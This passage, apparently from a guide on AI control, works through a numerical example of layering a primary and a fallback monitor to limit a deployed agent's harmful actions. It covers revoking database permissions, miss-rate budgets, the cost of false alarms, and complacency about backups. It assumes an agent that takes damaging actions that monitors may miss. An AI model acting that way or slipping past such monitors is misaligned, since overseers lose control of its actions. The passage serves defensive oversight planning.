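**Reducing demand** means giving the agent fewer chances to do damage. If half of its dangerous actions involve production databases and the company revokes its permission to change them, the number of attempts falls from 1,000 to 500. This works no matter how much the monitors' misses overlap, and it gives human reviewers less to check. The company loses whatever useful work the agent did with that permission. Smaller changes can be combined. With 500 attempts and a primary that misses 7%, about 19 harmful actions get through, even with the original backup.

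When nobody has measured how well the fallback works, the safest plan is to assume it catches nothing. The primary must then miss no more than 2% to meet the limit of 20, compared with 3.7% if the company counts on the fallback. The company can still keep the fallback running and count on it for some protection later if the evidence supports that.

Switching off an imperfect fallback would usually be a mistake. The fallback in the budget misses more than half of the harmful actions that reach it, but it still stops 46 a year. If each would cost $10,000 to repair, the fallback saves about $460,000 a year. If it also reads a million harmless actions a year, and each false alarm wastes $20 of someone's time, it pays for itself as long as it wrongly blocks fewer than about 2.3% of them.

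A fallback can also do harm by making people careless. The fuel depot guidance warns that people may take less care when they know someone will check their work. A development team might likewise accept a weaker primary monitor because it has a backup. In this example, the company would be worse off than with no fallback if the primary's miss rate rose from 10% to above about 18.5%. A team that believes its backup catches 90% of the primary's misses could easily let that happen, since it would still expect fewer than 20 harmful actions a year.
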